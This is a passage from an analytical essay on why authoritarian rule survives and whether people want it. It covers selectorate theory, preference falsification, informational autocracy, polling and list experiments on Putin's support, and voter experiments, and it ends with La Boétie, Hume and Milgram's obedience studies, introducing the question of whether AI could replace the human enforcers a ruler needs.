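Selectorate theory offers an explanation based on what a ruler must give supporters to stay in power. *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, sets out the theory. The selectorate, S, is everyone who has a formal role in choosing the leader and could become an essential supporter. The winning coalition, W, is the members of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a simple two-party democracy, S is the electorate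 and W is about half of it. In a one-party state that lets all adults vote for approved candidates, S may be millions of people and W a few hundred officials and officers.

The number of supporters a ruler needs, W, affects what he buys. Suppose he has $1 billion and could use it to build hospitals worth $500 to each citizen. If he needs 1,000 supporters, he can instead give each of them $1 million, which they will much prefer. If he needs ten million, the same money comes to only $100 each, and hospitals will win him more support.

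The ratio W/S affects how much the leader has to pay. A supporter who helps a challenger to power cannot be sure of keeping his place, because the challenger can later choose his coalition from the whole selectorate. If the challenger chooses at random, the supporter's chance of a place is W/S. When that ratio is small, a disloyal supporter will probably lose his income for good.

A simplified version of the model shows the effect. Let B be the ruler's annual budget and g the amount he pays each supporter per year. A challenger offers to divide his whole first-year budget among those who back him, so each would get B/W. After that he pays his supporters g as well, but each of his original backers has only a W/S chance of being among them. Let δ be the present value of a dollar received next year. A supporter stays loyal if

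g/(1−δ) ≥ B/W + [δ/(1−δ)] × (W/S) × g.

The left side is the value of staying with the ruler for good, and the right side is the value of joining the challenger. Rearranging gives the smallest share of the budget that the ruler must pay his coalition:

gW/B = (1−δ)/(1−δW/S).

If supporters value a payment next period at 90% of the same payment now (δ = 0.9), a ruler who needs 1,000 supporters from a selectorate of ten million has to pay them only about 10% of the budget. A junta leader who needs ten of the country's 20 senior officers has to pay 18%, or 40% if there are only 12 such officers. A dictator can therefore gain from holding mass elections or opening his party to millions of members, even if the voters and members never decide anything, because a larger selectorate makes his supporters easier to replace.

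Ordinary people's wishes don't count in this calculation unless the ruler needs their support. But it assumes that he can easily find new supporters, and a general who commands the troops around the capital may be very hard to replace.

The statistical evidence for selectorate theory is also disputed. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues reported that larger winning coalitions were associated with better government even after controlling for democracy. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued in 2008 that the method used to separate the effects of coalition size and democracy was faulty, and that most of the results disappeared when they corrected it. Since the measure of coalition size drew on the same data as a standard measure of democracy, it is hard to tell which of the two improves government.

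### Colleagues and crowds

A ruler who has bought a coalition still has to prevent its members from replacing him. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik distinguished two problems that every dictator faces: keeping the majority from rebelling ("authoritarian control") and dealing with the elite who govern with him ("authoritarian power-sharing"). By his count, the elite is the greater danger. Popular uprisings removed only about a tenth of the dictators who lost power irregularly, while coups removed far more.

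Power-sharing runs into the commitment problem because the allies' only real sanction against a dictator who breaks his word is to overthrow him, which is dangerous and may fail. Since they also cannot see everything he does, he can take a little more than his share, perhaps by putting a friend in charge of the secret police, and bet that they won't risk a coup over it. Each time he gets away with this, a coup becomes harder. Eventually his allies can no longer threaten him, and he has what Svolik calls an established autocracy.

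Fixed terms of office and regular meetings, such as those of Myerson's captains, can slow this process. They also protect the ruler from allies who would otherwise attack out of mistaken suspicion. But such rules work only while the allies are strong enough to punish a ruler who breaks them. China limited its presidents to two terms until 2018, when the legislature abolished the limit and allowed Xi Jinping to stay on.

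Solving one of these problems can make the other worse. An army strong enough to crush an uprising is also strong enough to remove the ruler. Egorov and Sonin describe a similar difficulty with appointments. Competent subordinates govern better but are more dangerous if they turn against the ruler, so dictators often surround themselves with loyal but incompetent people.

Both problems arose at once in Romania in December 1989. *Streets and Crowds in (Post-) Communist Romania* reports that a spontaneous uprising began in Timișoara while second- and third-rank officials, retired generals and secret police officers were already plotting against Nicolae Ceaușescu, and that the plotters used the uprising to take power. Most Romanians may have wanted him gone for years, but the timing of his fall depended on a crowd in one city and a group of insiders ready to exploit it.

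### Opposition that nobody can see

An unpopular regime can look secure until shortly before it falls. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), the economist Timur Kuran argued that this happens because people who dislike their government hide their dislike while the opposition seems weak. He called this preference falsification, which means publicly stating a political preference that differs from one's private one. His theory builds on threshold models by Mark Granovetter and Thomas Schelling. *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012) explains that in these models, very small differences between two populations can lead to very different results.

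In a hypothetical society of ten people, each person will join a protest only once a certain share of the population is already protesting. Their thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 per cent.

The person with a threshold of 0 protests alone, which brings the protest to 10%. Nobody else joins, because the next two people are waiting for 20%. An observer sees one dissident and nine apparently contented citizens.

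Now suppose that one of the two people with a threshold of 20 has a bad encounter with the police, and their threshold falls to 10. This person joins the dissident, bringing the protest to 20%. The other person with a threshold of 20 then joins, bringing it to 30%. The person waiting for 30% joins next, followed by those waiting for 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%. The protest stops at 90%, because the last person will join only if everyone else is already protesting.

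The average threshold has fallen only from 47% to 46%, so even a perfect survey of people's willingness to protest would have shown almost no change. The outcome also depends on whose threshold falls. If the person with a threshold of 70% had become much angrier and dropped to 30%, the protest would still have stalled at 10%. Neither the government nor its opponents can know which grievance will set off a revolt unless they know everyone's threshold, and people have good reason to hide theirs.

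The example also shows that public obedience is poor evidence of support, since all nine people who eventually protest may have hated the government from the start. In *Now out of Never*, his 1991 article on the revolutions in Eastern Europe, Kuran wrote that people who hid their opposition misled one another and gave governments they despised an "aura of invincibility". Private opinion is unlikely to have changed as quickly as the size of the demonstrations in Leipzig, which grew from about 70,000 people on 9 October 1989 to roughly 300,000 two weeks later.

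Kuran's theory is hard to test because a genuinely popular government would look the same from outside. If the nine silent citizens are content, the protest also stays at 10%. After a revolution, people have a new reason to lie, because it is safer to say they always opposed the old regime. Hidden opposition can therefore explain almost any sudden collapse after it has happened. Researchers need evidence of private opinion from before the collapse, for example from surveys that let people answer without revealing their own view.

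### Popular because people are misled

Some economists think many modern dictators face little hidden hatred. In *Informational Autocrats*, Guriev and Treisman (2019) argue that rulers such as Vladimir Putin and Hugo Chávez were genuinely popular for long periods because they persuaded the public that they were competent. On this view, people want good government but are wrong about who will provide it.

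In their model, a ruler is either competent or incompetent, and only a small informed elite can tell which. The public judges him by its standard of living, by state propaganda and by what the elite says in independent media. If people conclude that he is incompetent, they overthrow him. He can censor the elite or buy its silence, but this uses money that would otherwise raise living standards. Manipulation works best in countries at middle levels of development, because repression is often cheaper in very poor countries and the educated elite is too large to silence in highly developed ones.

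Egorov and Sonin show how propaganda can work even on sensible people who know the ruler controls it. Suppose citizens think there is a 30% chance that their ruler is strong, and will keep him only if they believe the chance is at least 50%. Without further information, they will remove him. If state media always praise him, they learn nothing from the praise and will still remove him.

But suppose the media always praise a strong ruler and praise a weak one only three-sevenths of the time. Citizens then hear true praise in 30% of cases and false praise in another 30%. When they hear praise, the chance that he is strong is exactly 50%, so they keep him. He survives 60% of the time, twice as often as he would if they knew whether he was strong. This depends on his letting the media criticise him in the other cases. If citizens think there is more than about a 43% chance that he will override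 the media whenever they are about to criticise him, they will not keep him even when the media praise him.

Guriev and Treisman also collected evidence that dictators' methods have changed. Among dictators who lasted at least five years, 62% of those who took power in the 1980s presided over more than ten political killings a year, compared with 28% of those who took power in the 2000s. The share who held more than 1,000 political prisoners in their worst year fell from 59% for the 1970s group to 16% for the 2000s group. Those who still repressed their opponents tried harder to hide it. When an aide suggested threatening to kill a television owner, Peru's intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, reminded him of the trouble General Pinochet had got into. Montesinos instead had the owner stripped of his citizenship, and the owner lost the station under the rules on foreign ownership.

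The researchers also compared leaders' speeches. Words connected with violence made up 1.41% of the words in speeches by openly repressive dictators such as Stalin and Franco, 0.51% for informational autocrats and 0.65% for democratic leaders. But the researchers chose which leaders to include, and only five were informational autocrats, so the comparison is better as an illustration than as a test.

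Their strongest evidence about what the public believes comes from the Gallup World Poll for 2006 to 2017. If censorship fools most people but not the elite, educated people should be more aware of it. In countries with a free press, people with and without a higher education degree were equally likely to say that the media had a lot of freedom. A gap appeared as censorship increased, reaching almost 8 percentage points, with educated people more sceptical. Educated people in authoritarian states were also less likely to approve of the country's leaders, although they were more satisfied with their own lives.

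This fits the theory, but people with degrees may also care more about political freedom, which would make them disapprove of a dictator even if everyone knew the same facts about him. And with a gap of 8 points, many people with degrees still think the media are free, while many without degrees know they are not. Censorship seems to mislead some people, but probably too few to explain all of a dictator's support.

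Guriev and Treisman disagree with Kuran about what citizens privately think of a ruler, and so about what would bring him down. In Kuran's account, people already hate him in secret and need to learn that others do too, whereas Guriev and Treisman think people admire him by mistake and need to learn the truth about him. In Ukraine in 2000, a tape seemed to implicate President Leonid Kuchma in the killing of a journalist, and large demonstrations followed. Guriev and Treisman think the tape damaged his image, but it may also have led people who already distrusted him to expect that others would protest too.

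Informational autocracy also changes the fourth account. A ruler who needs to be popular depends on the public more than one who needs only a thousand loyal officers. The theory still explains authoritarian rule without popular demand only if people support the leader because he seems competent, and would not free him from checks if they knew the truth.

### The problem of elections

The fourth account works best for regimes that began with a coup or a conquest. Soldiers do not need public support to seize power, and they can hold it for decades if the public cannot coordinate against them. But most long-lasting dictators no longer come to power this way. In Guriev and Treisman's data, 14% of those who took office in the 1970s were originally elected, compared with 56% of those who took office in the 2000s.

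An election removes much of the coordination problem. Voting is secret and quick, and voters don't have to guess how many others will take part. If a candidate says openly that he will remove the checks on his power and still wins, the public's inability to act together cannot explain his victory. Chávez, who had led a failed coup in 1992, campaigned in 1998 on replacing Venezuela's constitution and won with 56% of the vote.

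Defenders of the account can reply that such voters were mistaken rather than authoritarian. Guriev and Treisman think that citizens can come to believe "rationally but incorrectly" that a ruler is competent and public-spirited. People who believe this may see little danger in letting him govern without a troublesome legislature. The reply is persuasive for incumbents, who can use state television and public money to improve their image, but less so for a first-time candidate such as Chávez, who controlled neither.

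They can also reply that voters can choose only among candidates put forward by organised groups. Venezuelans who wanted to punish the old parties might have voted for Chávez despite his plans for the constitution, although his main rival, Henrique Salas Römer, also ran as an outsider. But Venezuelans then voted separately on the constitution, and 72% approved it. Turnout was about 44%, so slightly under a third of registered voters voted yes. An active minority therefore decided the result, as the account would predict, though floods kept some people at home and opponents didn't have to organise in secret to vote no.

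The reply fits Peru better. Alberto Fujimori did not campaign in 1990 on closing the congress, and the public had no vote on the matter before he sent in troops to close it in 1992. Yet polls taken soon afterwards, before Montesinos had built up his system of bribing television stations, found that a large majority approved.

The fourth account explains much of what happens once such a leader is in office. He can place allies in the courts and the army, reward a small coalition, frighten his opponents and make each of them feel alone. Voters who regret their choice may then be unable to reverse it. The account explains much less about why they chose him. To explain that, we would need to know whether they would still have picked him over a rival who offered the same policies and kept the checks in place.

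## Whether people want authoritarian rule

The four explanations differ on what people would say if they could speak safely and knew what their ruler was doing. The fear, dominance and bargain accounts predict that a large part of the public would sincerely support authoritarian rule. The organisational account predicts that most people are putting up with it, hiding their opposition, or supporting a ruler because they have false beliefs about him. Asking people is the obvious test, but they may misunderstand the question, lie, or give an answer that has little to do with how they would vote.

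### How many people approve of a strong leader

Pew Research Center's *Attitudes toward different types of government systems* reports a 2023 survey in which people in 24 countries rated how good or bad it would be to have a system where "a strong leader can make decisions without interference from parliament or the courts". In the median country, 26% called this a good way to govern, and majorities rejected it in all but five countries. Adding those who approved of military rule raises the median to 31% (Pew Research Center, 2024).

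VOA reported that support was highest in India, at 67%. About half of Indonesians approved, and Mexicans and Kenyans were roughly evenly split. At least a quarter approved in Japan, Poland, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

Pew had asked the same question in 2017. Bloomberg's *Indians, Indonesians Like Idea of Unrestricted Executive Power* (2017) reports support of 55% in India, 22% in the United States, 9% in Sweden and 6% in Germany, with a median of about 26% across 38 countries. Of the 22 countries that Pew could compare, support rose in eight, including India, Germany, Mexico, Kenya, Brazil and Argentina. It fell in Hungary, Israel, Italy and Sweden. So there was no general surge in demand for strong leaders during those six years, although autocratisation peaked midway through.

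The World Values Survey has included a similar question since 1995, about a leader who does not have to bother with parliament and elections. Democracy Digest's *Rift in democratic attitudes opening up across the world* reports that more than two-fifths of respondents in the latest wave were in favour, and that support had grown in most regions but least in healthy democracies. Another Democracy Digest summary, *World Values Survey confirms democracy's long-term, but fragile appeal*, puts support at 52%. Neither explains the difference, though the average can change a great deal depending on which countries are included. A new wave began in 2024 and should finish this year, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey*.

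People in poorer countries were more favourable to authoritarian rule in Pew's survey. People with less education were more likely to approve of it in 15 of the 24 countries, and people with lower incomes in 11. These patterns do little to show which explanation is right, because poorer people may feel more threatened, but they may also have more to gain from a bargain or see less independent news.

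### What people mean when they approve

Pew's question doesn't mention elections, so a respondent might be happy for a leader to ignore parliament and the courts but still expect to be able to vote him out. The World Values Survey combines parliament and elections in one question, so a person who despises parliament but values elections can't answer accurately. Pew's word "interference" may also raise support, because it suggests that courts get in the way of useful work.

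People could approve of more than one system in answering either question. In every country Pew surveyed, a majority also called representative democracy a good way to govern. In India, where 67% approved of an unchecked leader, at least one person in six must have approved of both. The 55% of Indians who approved in 2017 had said only that such a system would be good, but Bloomberg described them as people who "prefer a strong leader".

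Small changes in wording also have large effects. Ipsos' *Support for populist ideas remains strong* reports that 64% of respondents across the countries surveyed wanted a strong leader to take the country back from the rich and powerful. In Germany, 24% wanted a leader willing to break the rules, the lowest share in any country but four times the share of Germans who approved of an unchecked leader in Pew's 2017 survey. Some of the difference may reflect a change in German opinion, since support on Pew's question rose after 2017.

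Many people also seem to answer with a particular leader in mind. The AmericasBarometer survey includes a question about having a strong leader "even if the leader bends the rules to get things done". Good Authority's *More Republicans now support "strong leaders" who "bend the rules"* (2026) reports that 58% of American Republicans approved in 2025, with Donald Trump in office, about 34 points more than in 2023 under Joe Biden. Democrats were more favourable than Republicans in 2023.

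A lasting disposition to submit should not more than double in two years because a different party won an election. The dominance account fits this result better, because it predicts that people will welcome a forceful leader who is on their side. But a simpler explanation, that people dislike checks on presidents they voted for, also fits. Good Authority suggests that Republicans may be less committed to democratic norms than Democrats, and notes that a Democratic victory in 2028 would help test this.

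People can also support a strongman without wanting strongman rule. *Study identifies two distinct types of populist voters* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a survey by Anna Brigevich and Andrea Wagner of about 1,000 people in each of nine countries. In six countries, including Hungary, Poland and Brazil, people with authoritarian attitudes were more likely to support a right-wing populist leader. In France and Canada, support was mainly associated with hostility to elites and a wish to give ordinary people more say. In the United States, neither set of attitudes predicted support for Trump. Fear and dominance may therefore explain more of the demand for strongmen in some countries than in others, though a survey taken at one time cannot show whether the attitudes came before the support.

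### Wanting a strong leader for a purpose

*A Causal Map Framework to Explain Support for Strong Leaders in Politics* (Rigoli, 2026) distinguishes people who want a strong leader as an end in itself from those who want one as a means to something else. Rigoli's example is the Roman Republic, whose aristocracy had expelled its kings and divided power among officials with short terms. In a severe crisis, the Senate could still appoint a dictator, who held almost absolute power for at most six months. Rigoli infers that senators who disliked one-man rule accepted it because they thought that a dictator would unite the community, that unity was needed to overcome the crisis, and that failure would do great harm.

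A simplified version of his model shows how these beliefs combine. Let y be the chance that the community unites under a strong leader and z the chance that it unites under a weak one. Let k be the chance of solving the problem if people are united, j the chance if they are divided, and C the cost of failure. The loss that a person expects a strong leader to prevent is

C × (y − z) × (k − j).

Suppose someone thinks a strong leader would raise the chance of unity from 30% to 80%, and that unity would raise the chance of success from 50% to 90%. The leader would then raise the chance of success by 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 percentage points. If the person comes to believe the leader would divide the country instead, this benefit disappears, however frightening the crisis is. A threat therefore increases support only among people who already think such a leader would help.

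In three online experiments, participants read short descriptions of imaginary situations, and the results matched these predictions. The results are limited evidence for the bargain account, because an experimenter who describes a leader as useful gives participants a good reason to support him. They show that people can reason this way, but not how many real supporters of strong leaders do.

### Whether people tell pollsters the truth

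People in a dictatorship may also misstate their political preferences out of fear, which is known as preference falsification. In 2024, between 85% and 87% of Russians told the Levada Center, a Russian polling organisation, that they approved of Vladimir Putin (iStories, 2024). If most of those answers came from fear, the figures would be weak evidence of what Russians want.

A list experiment lets people answer without revealing their own view. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups and show each group a list of politicians. They ask each person how many of the politicians they support, but not which ones. The lists are identical except that one also includes Putin, so any difference between the groups' average counts should be due to him.

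Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2015) used this method in two Levada surveys for *Is Putin's Popularity Real?*. In January 2015, one group saw a list of three party leaders, Vladimir Zhirinovsky, Gennady Zyuganov and Sergei Mironov, and supported 1.11 of them on average. Another group saw the same list with Putin added and supported 1.92 of the four. The difference of 0.81 implies that 81% supported Putin, compared with 86% who said so when asked directly. A second list, with Stalin, Brezhnev and Yeltsin in place of the party leaders, gave an estimate of 79%.

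The method does not protect people who see Putin's name and answer "none", since that answer reveals that they do not support him. A frightened person might answer "one" instead. About a third of the people who saw Putin's name answered "one". If all of them were lying, Putin's support would have been only about 45%. Frye and colleagues thought this very unlikely, since it would mean that nobody supported Putin alone.

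The researchers repeated the experiment between 2020 and 2022, by which time Russia had become more repressive, and the gap between the two methods had grown much wider. They might have concluded that about 20% of Russians were now hiding their opposition. But they had also tested politicians whom Russians had little reason to lie about, such as Fidel Castro and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023), in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, found similar gaps for them:

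| | Support when asked directly | Support estimated from lists |
|---|---|---|
| Putin, January 2015 | 86% | 79–81% |
| Castro, March 2015 | 60% | 51% |
| Putin, March 2021 | 63% | 40–44% |
| Castro, March 2021 | 56% | 34% |
| Brezhnev, June 2021 | 61% | 39% |
| Putin, June 2022 | 84% | 55–63% |
| Castro, June 2022 | 54% | 23–40% |

The gap for Castro probably comes from artificial deflation, people's tendency to undercount items on a longer list, since it is hard to believe that a fifth of Russians were afraid to admit that they disliked him. If the gap for Castro measures this error, we can subtract it from the gap for Putin. That leaves almost nothing in March 2021. In June 2022 it leaves about 7 points with one kind of list and slightly below zero with another. Each list estimate has a margin of error of around 9 points, so these results are compatible with no lying or with a fair amount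 of it.

In 2021, soon after the opposition leader Alexei Navalny was arrested, about a fifth of Russians said they supported him when asked directly, and two of the three list estimates were almost the same. If list estimates are generally too low, his real support must have been higher than people admitted. Russians may therefore have been fairly honest about Putin while concealing their sympathy for his main opponent.

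Frye and colleagues think Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, though they do not claim to have settled the matter. The polls give some support to this view. The share of people who said they approved of Putin when asked directly fell from 86% in January 2015 to 63% in late 2020, while the state was becoming more repressive. If people had been answering mainly out of fear, that share should have risen.

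Russia may not be typical. In online list experiments in China in 2020, estimated support for Xi Jinping was between 65% and 70%, compared with about 95% when researchers asked directly. Artificial deflation could account for some of that gap too. But respondents who feared online surveillance may have hidden their opposition even in the list experiments, in which case true support would be lower than estimated.

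Widespread hidden hatred is therefore a poor explanation of Putin's position in these years, which is evidence against one version of the organisational account. The finding is consistent with Guriev and Treisman's version, because a list experiment would also count people whom state television has misled about Putin as supporters. Approving of Putin also doesn't show that someone would want his successor to have the same powers.

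### What voters will give up for democracy

Asking voters to choose between candidates comes closer to the decision they face in an election. In *Democracy in America?*, Graham and Svolik (2020) showed about 1,700 Americans pairs of imaginary candidates and asked which they would vote for. They randomly varied the candidates' party, policies and personal details, and gave some candidates an undemocratic position, such as closing polling stations in areas that supported the other party, ignoring court rulings or prosecuting critical journalists. Because the assignment was random, the votes a candidate lost by taking such a position show how much voters cared about it.

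Candidates who took an undemocratic position lost about 11.7% of their vote share. In contests where candidates combined party and policy as they usually do in real elections, the loss was only 3.5%. Only 13.1% of respondents were willing to punish an undemocratic candidate when that meant voting against their own party. Republicans and Democrats were about equally lenient towards their own side. Voters also punished extramarital affairs and underpaid taxes more severely than attacks on democracy.

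Ignorance does not explain this leniency, because the vast majority of respondents could tell democratic practices from undemocratic ones. Graham and Svolik's explanation is polarisation. In their model, a voter's satisfaction with a candidate falls with the square of the distance between their policies, and falls by a further fixed amount, δ, if the candidate is undemocratic. With one policy issue of weight α and two candidates a distance D apart, the voters who will always choose the more democratic candidate occupy a stretch of the policy scale with length

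δ/(αD).

Suppose voters are spread evenly along a scale from 0 to 10, with α = 1 and δ = 4. If the candidates stand at 4 and 6, the voters who would switch candidates to defend democracy are those between 4 and 6, or 20% of the electorate. Half of them would normally support the candidate at 6, so he loses 10% of the electorate if he takes an undemocratic position. If the candidates stand at 1 and 9, only 5% of voters would switch, and the candidate at 9 loses only 2.5%. The voters care about democracy as much as before, but defending it now means electing someone whose policies they like much less than those of their usual candidate.

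In the experiment, centrists who saw little difference between the candidates' policies punished undemocratic behaviour at four times the rate of voters who strongly favoured one candidate. Voters also punished it less as the candidates' policies moved further apart.

Montana's 2017 special election for the House of Representatives provided a test with real votes. The day before the election, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a journalist. Many people had already voted by post, so Graham and Svolik compared the shift in postal votes with the shift in election-day votes in each precinct. Voters punished him by crossing party lines only in moderate precincts, and he won. The assault is an imperfect example of an attack on democracy, since voters could condemn it simply as violence.

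Graham and Svolik call the public's ability to protect democracy "strikingly limited", but even a small group of defectors can decide an election. If 13.1% of a party's voters switched sides and no one else did, the party would lose any district where it normally wins less than about 57% of the vote. An undemocratic politician is much safer in a district that his party dominates, and safer still if he can draw the district's boundaries.

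### Toleration and desire

Candidates lost votes by taking undemocratic positions, which should have gained them votes if voters wanted authoritarian rule. The typical voter was therefore tolerating something he disliked for the sake of a party or policy he liked. These voters valued democracy enough to make small sacrifices for it.

A minority could want authoritarian rule even if voters on average do not. In Democracy Paradox's interview *Milan Svolik Asks* (2026), Svolik said he had run similar experiments in about 20 countries and had found hardly any where voters on average were indifferent to undemocratic behaviour or rewarded it. He had also looked for smaller groups that were indifferent or rewarded it. People with an authoritarian predisposition, who prefer obedient children to curious ones, were more tolerant of undemocratic candidates but still punished them somewhat. People who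 said living in a democracy mattered little to them were at most indifferent.

People who value obedience also preferred the democratic candidate when nothing else was at stake. This is a serious problem for the fear account, because they should be the most likely to find relief in submitting. Defenders of the account can reply that a survey does not frighten the people who take it. Experiments that do frighten people usually measure attitudes rather than choices, so a useful next step would be to frighten some participants before asking them to choose between Svolik's candidates.

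There are other reasons not to treat the result as final. Respondents may be ashamed to reward a candidate for prosecuting journalists, even in an anonymous survey. The candidates are strangers described only by a list of characteristics, so respondents don't feel the loyalty that a real leader can inspire. The violations are also fairly modest, since no candidate proposes to abolish elections.

The podcast's host, Justin Kempf, also objected that in real politics people often support an undemocratic act because they think it protects democracy from the other side, as when Californians approved redrawing their electoral map to counter similar moves elsewhere. An experiment that only labels one candidate's position leaves little room for such excuses. Svolik has tried to measure this by asking people how democratic a practice is when a foreign government adopts it. About 15 minutes later,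 he offers them a candidate who proposes the same thing. Most of those who chose such a candidate had already recognised the practice as undemocratic, so he thinks they were knowingly making a trade-off.

People may accept less democracy in return for competence as well as policy. Svolik's example is Singapore, where he thinks most people would still choose the governing People's Action Party in a free contest because it has brought wealth and security. *Of course people can reject democracy* cites similar evidence from Hungary. In a 2022 survey, a comfortable majority approved of Viktor Orbán's performance as prime minister, although a sizeable share agreed that the country had become less democratic under him.

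### How experience changes demand

People's commitment to democracy also depends on the governments they have lived under. In *On the endogeneity of political preferences* (2015), the economists Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln and Matthias Schündeln analysed about 380,000 survey responses from 104 countries. They compared people in the same country and year who had spent different lengths of time under democracy, for instance because only the older ones had lived through an earlier democratic period. Those with more experience of democracy supported it more. About eight and a half extra years of democracy increased support as much as having a secondary rather than only a primary education.

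This makes new democracies vulnerable, since their citizens have had little time to become attached to democracy. It may also partly explain Pew's finding that support for strong leaders is lower in healthier democracies. Low demand for a strong leader may help keep a country democratic, but living in a democracy also seems to reduce that demand.

In *(Successful) Democracies Breed Their Own Support* (2021), Daron Acemoglu, Nicolás Ajzenman and colleagues compared age groups within more than 110 countries. They found that living under democracy increased support for it, and that almost all of this effect came from democracies that had performed well. They measured performance by economic growth, peace, political stability, low corruption and good public services. To check that supportive populations were not creating the successful democracies, they also studied immigrants, whose views still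 reflected the countries they had left.

If living under democracy were valuable mainly because it taught people to enjoy political freedom, even a poor and corrupt democracy should build some support. Such democracies build very little, which favours the bargain account and fits El Salvador, where decades of elected government before Bukele had not brought safety. Opinion across Latin America has recently moved towards democracy. At the launch of a September 2026 report, the survey researcher Mariana Rodríguez Vargas told OSV News that 65% of adults in the region now think democracy is better than any other system, the first broad increase in a decade.

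Information can also change whether people want authoritarian rule, but they may not look for it. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), the economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave university students in Beijing free software to reach websites that the Chinese government blocks. They followed about 1,800 students for 18 months. Nearly half of those offered the software never used it, and almost none of those who did use it spent time on foreign news sites. Access alone had little effect on what students knew or believed.

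Chen and Yang also encouraged some of the students to read foreign news by sending them quizzes with small cash rewards. These students kept reading it after the rewards stopped. They became better informed about censored events, more critical of the government and more pessimistic about the economy. They told their roommates some of what they learned, but not enough to spread it widely.

The result supports Guriev and Treisman's view that approval of an authoritarian government can depend on ignorance. But most of the students had not been trying hard to get past the censors. They may have trusted domestic news or not known what they were missing. In either case, a government could leave gaps in its censorship without much risk. The students attended elite universities and could expect to do well under the existing system, so people with more grievances might have tried harder.

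### Following the same people

The bargain account best fits the candidate experiments and the effect of successful democracies, because in both cases people weigh democracy against other things they value. The Beijing experiment and the scarcity of voters who reward undemocratic acts lend support to the organisational account. The dominance account helps explain why Republicans' views of strong leaders changed when their own leader took office. Surveys linking threat with approval of autocracy support the fear account more than any of the studies of how people choose do.

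Most of this evidence compares different people, or the same people over a few minutes or months. The World Values Survey interviews new respondents in each wave, so it cannot show whether a particular person wanted a strong leader before democracy declined or got used to one afterwards. A panel survey can show this because it interviews the same people repeatedly. The foundation Democracy Fund has run one in the United States, and The UnPopulist's *Americans May Be Turning Against Representative Democracy* reports that many respondents set aside their commitment to democratic principles when their party's interests were at stake.

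To separate the four explanations, researchers would need panels in several democracies, begun before anyone knew which of them would decline. Each round would repeat the candidate experiment, ask about threats, living standards and knowledge of current events, and include list experiments with placebo names. If democracy then broke down in some of the countries, the explanations would predict different changes:

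| Explanation | Expected change in the same people |
|---|---|
| Fear | Those who come to feel threatened or powerless start to favour unchecked rule, before the ruler has delivered anything |
| Dominance | Those who grow angry at a rival group favour a forceful leader from their own side, and his opponents grow more resentful |
| Bargain | Support follows what the ruler delivers, and falls among those who stop benefiting |
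| Organisation | Most people's private preference for checks hardly changes, but they hide it or lose access to the truth about the ruler |

Such a study would be hard to finish. Respondents would become more cautious as the government became more dangerous, and those with most to fear might drop out. The researchers would have to keep names and answers outside the country, and might have to stop interviewing if they could no longer protect respondents.

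## Whether rulers need many people to obey, and whether AI could replace them

A ruler can survive without the public's approval as long as enough people carry out his orders. His security then depends on how many people he needs and how likely they are to refuse. AI could change both if it took over the work of soldiers and officials.

### The claim that no ruler governs alone

In *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, written around 1550, Étienne de La Boétie asked why whole nations put up with a tyrant who has "no other power than the power they give him". He thought five or six confidants keep a tyrant in power, rather than his guards, and noted that Roman emperors' own archers had killed more emperors than they had saved. Six hundred people profit under the six confidants, and those six hundred give posts in the provinces and the treasury to six thousand more. La Boétie followed this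 chain down to millions of people who would lose something if the tyrant fell.

La Boétie's confidants resemble the winning coalition of selectorate theory, but his ruler also needs people lower down to do work such as collecting taxes. La Boétie concluded that a people could free itself simply by ceasing to obey, though he did not explain how millions of people would all stop at once.

David Hume took up the same puzzle two centuries later in *Of the First Principles of Government*. He observed that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers have only opinion to support them. By opinion he meant mainly the beliefs that a government is useful and that it has a right to rule. A sultan of Egypt might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his Mamluks, the soldiers who kept him in power, "like men, by their opinion".

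Hume also explained why a tyrant cannot rule by fear alone. One man can physically overpower only a few people, so a tyrant is frightening only if people believe that others will obey him. This argument depends on technology. Someone who commanded thousands of armed machines could frighten a population without anyone else's help, and would not need to persuade soldiers like the Mamluks to obey.

### How readily people obey

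Even if rulers need other people's obedience, it may be easy to get. The psychologist Stanley Milgram tested how readily people obey in experiments at Yale in 1961 and 1962. An experimenter told each participant to give a man an electric shock whenever he made a mistake in a memory test, and to increase the shock each time, from 15 volts up to 450. The shocks were fake and the man was working for Milgram. In the baseline version, participants could hear him screaming in the next room, and 25 of 40 went all the way to 450 volts. Psychiatrists who read the procedure had expected about one person in a thousand to do so. Many accounts give a figure of 65%, which comes from similar versions in which 26 of 40 obeyed.

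Milgram ran 23 versions in all. Nick Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined the 21 in which obeying meant going to the maximum, and found that 43.6% of the 740 participants did so. The rate varied enormously:

| Version | Went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else gives the shocks while the participant reads out the questions | 37 of 40 |
| Baseline | 25 of 40 |
| Victim sits in the same room | 16 of 40 |
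| Participant holds the victim's hand to the shock plate | 12 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves the room | 9 of 40 |
| Two experimenters give opposite instructions | 4 of 20 |
| Victim is the participant's friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Two fellow participants refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Participant chooses the level of shock | 1 of 40 |

Hardly anyone gave the maximum shock when free to choose, so most of those who obeyed probably did not enjoy hurting people. People obeyed most when someone else gave the shocks, and much less when they knew the victim or saw others refuse. A ruler would therefore get more obedience by keeping enforcers away from their own towns and from anyone who has already disobeyed. The groups were small, though, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

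Later researchers have mostly stopped Milgram's procedure early for ethical reasons. In *Replicating Milgram*, Burger (2009) ended it at 150 volts, when participants first heard the victim protest. According to The Psychologist, 70% were willing to continue, compared with 82.5% of Milgram's participants. In Milgram's study, 79% of those who passed 150 volts went on to the end, so Burger inferred that most of his participants would have too. In *Perpetrator as a Potential Victim*, 35 of 40 participants pressed all ten buttons on a shorter shock generator. Half of the 40 expected to swap places with the victim afterwards, and 18 of those 20 still obeyed, so fear of retaliation did little to stop them.

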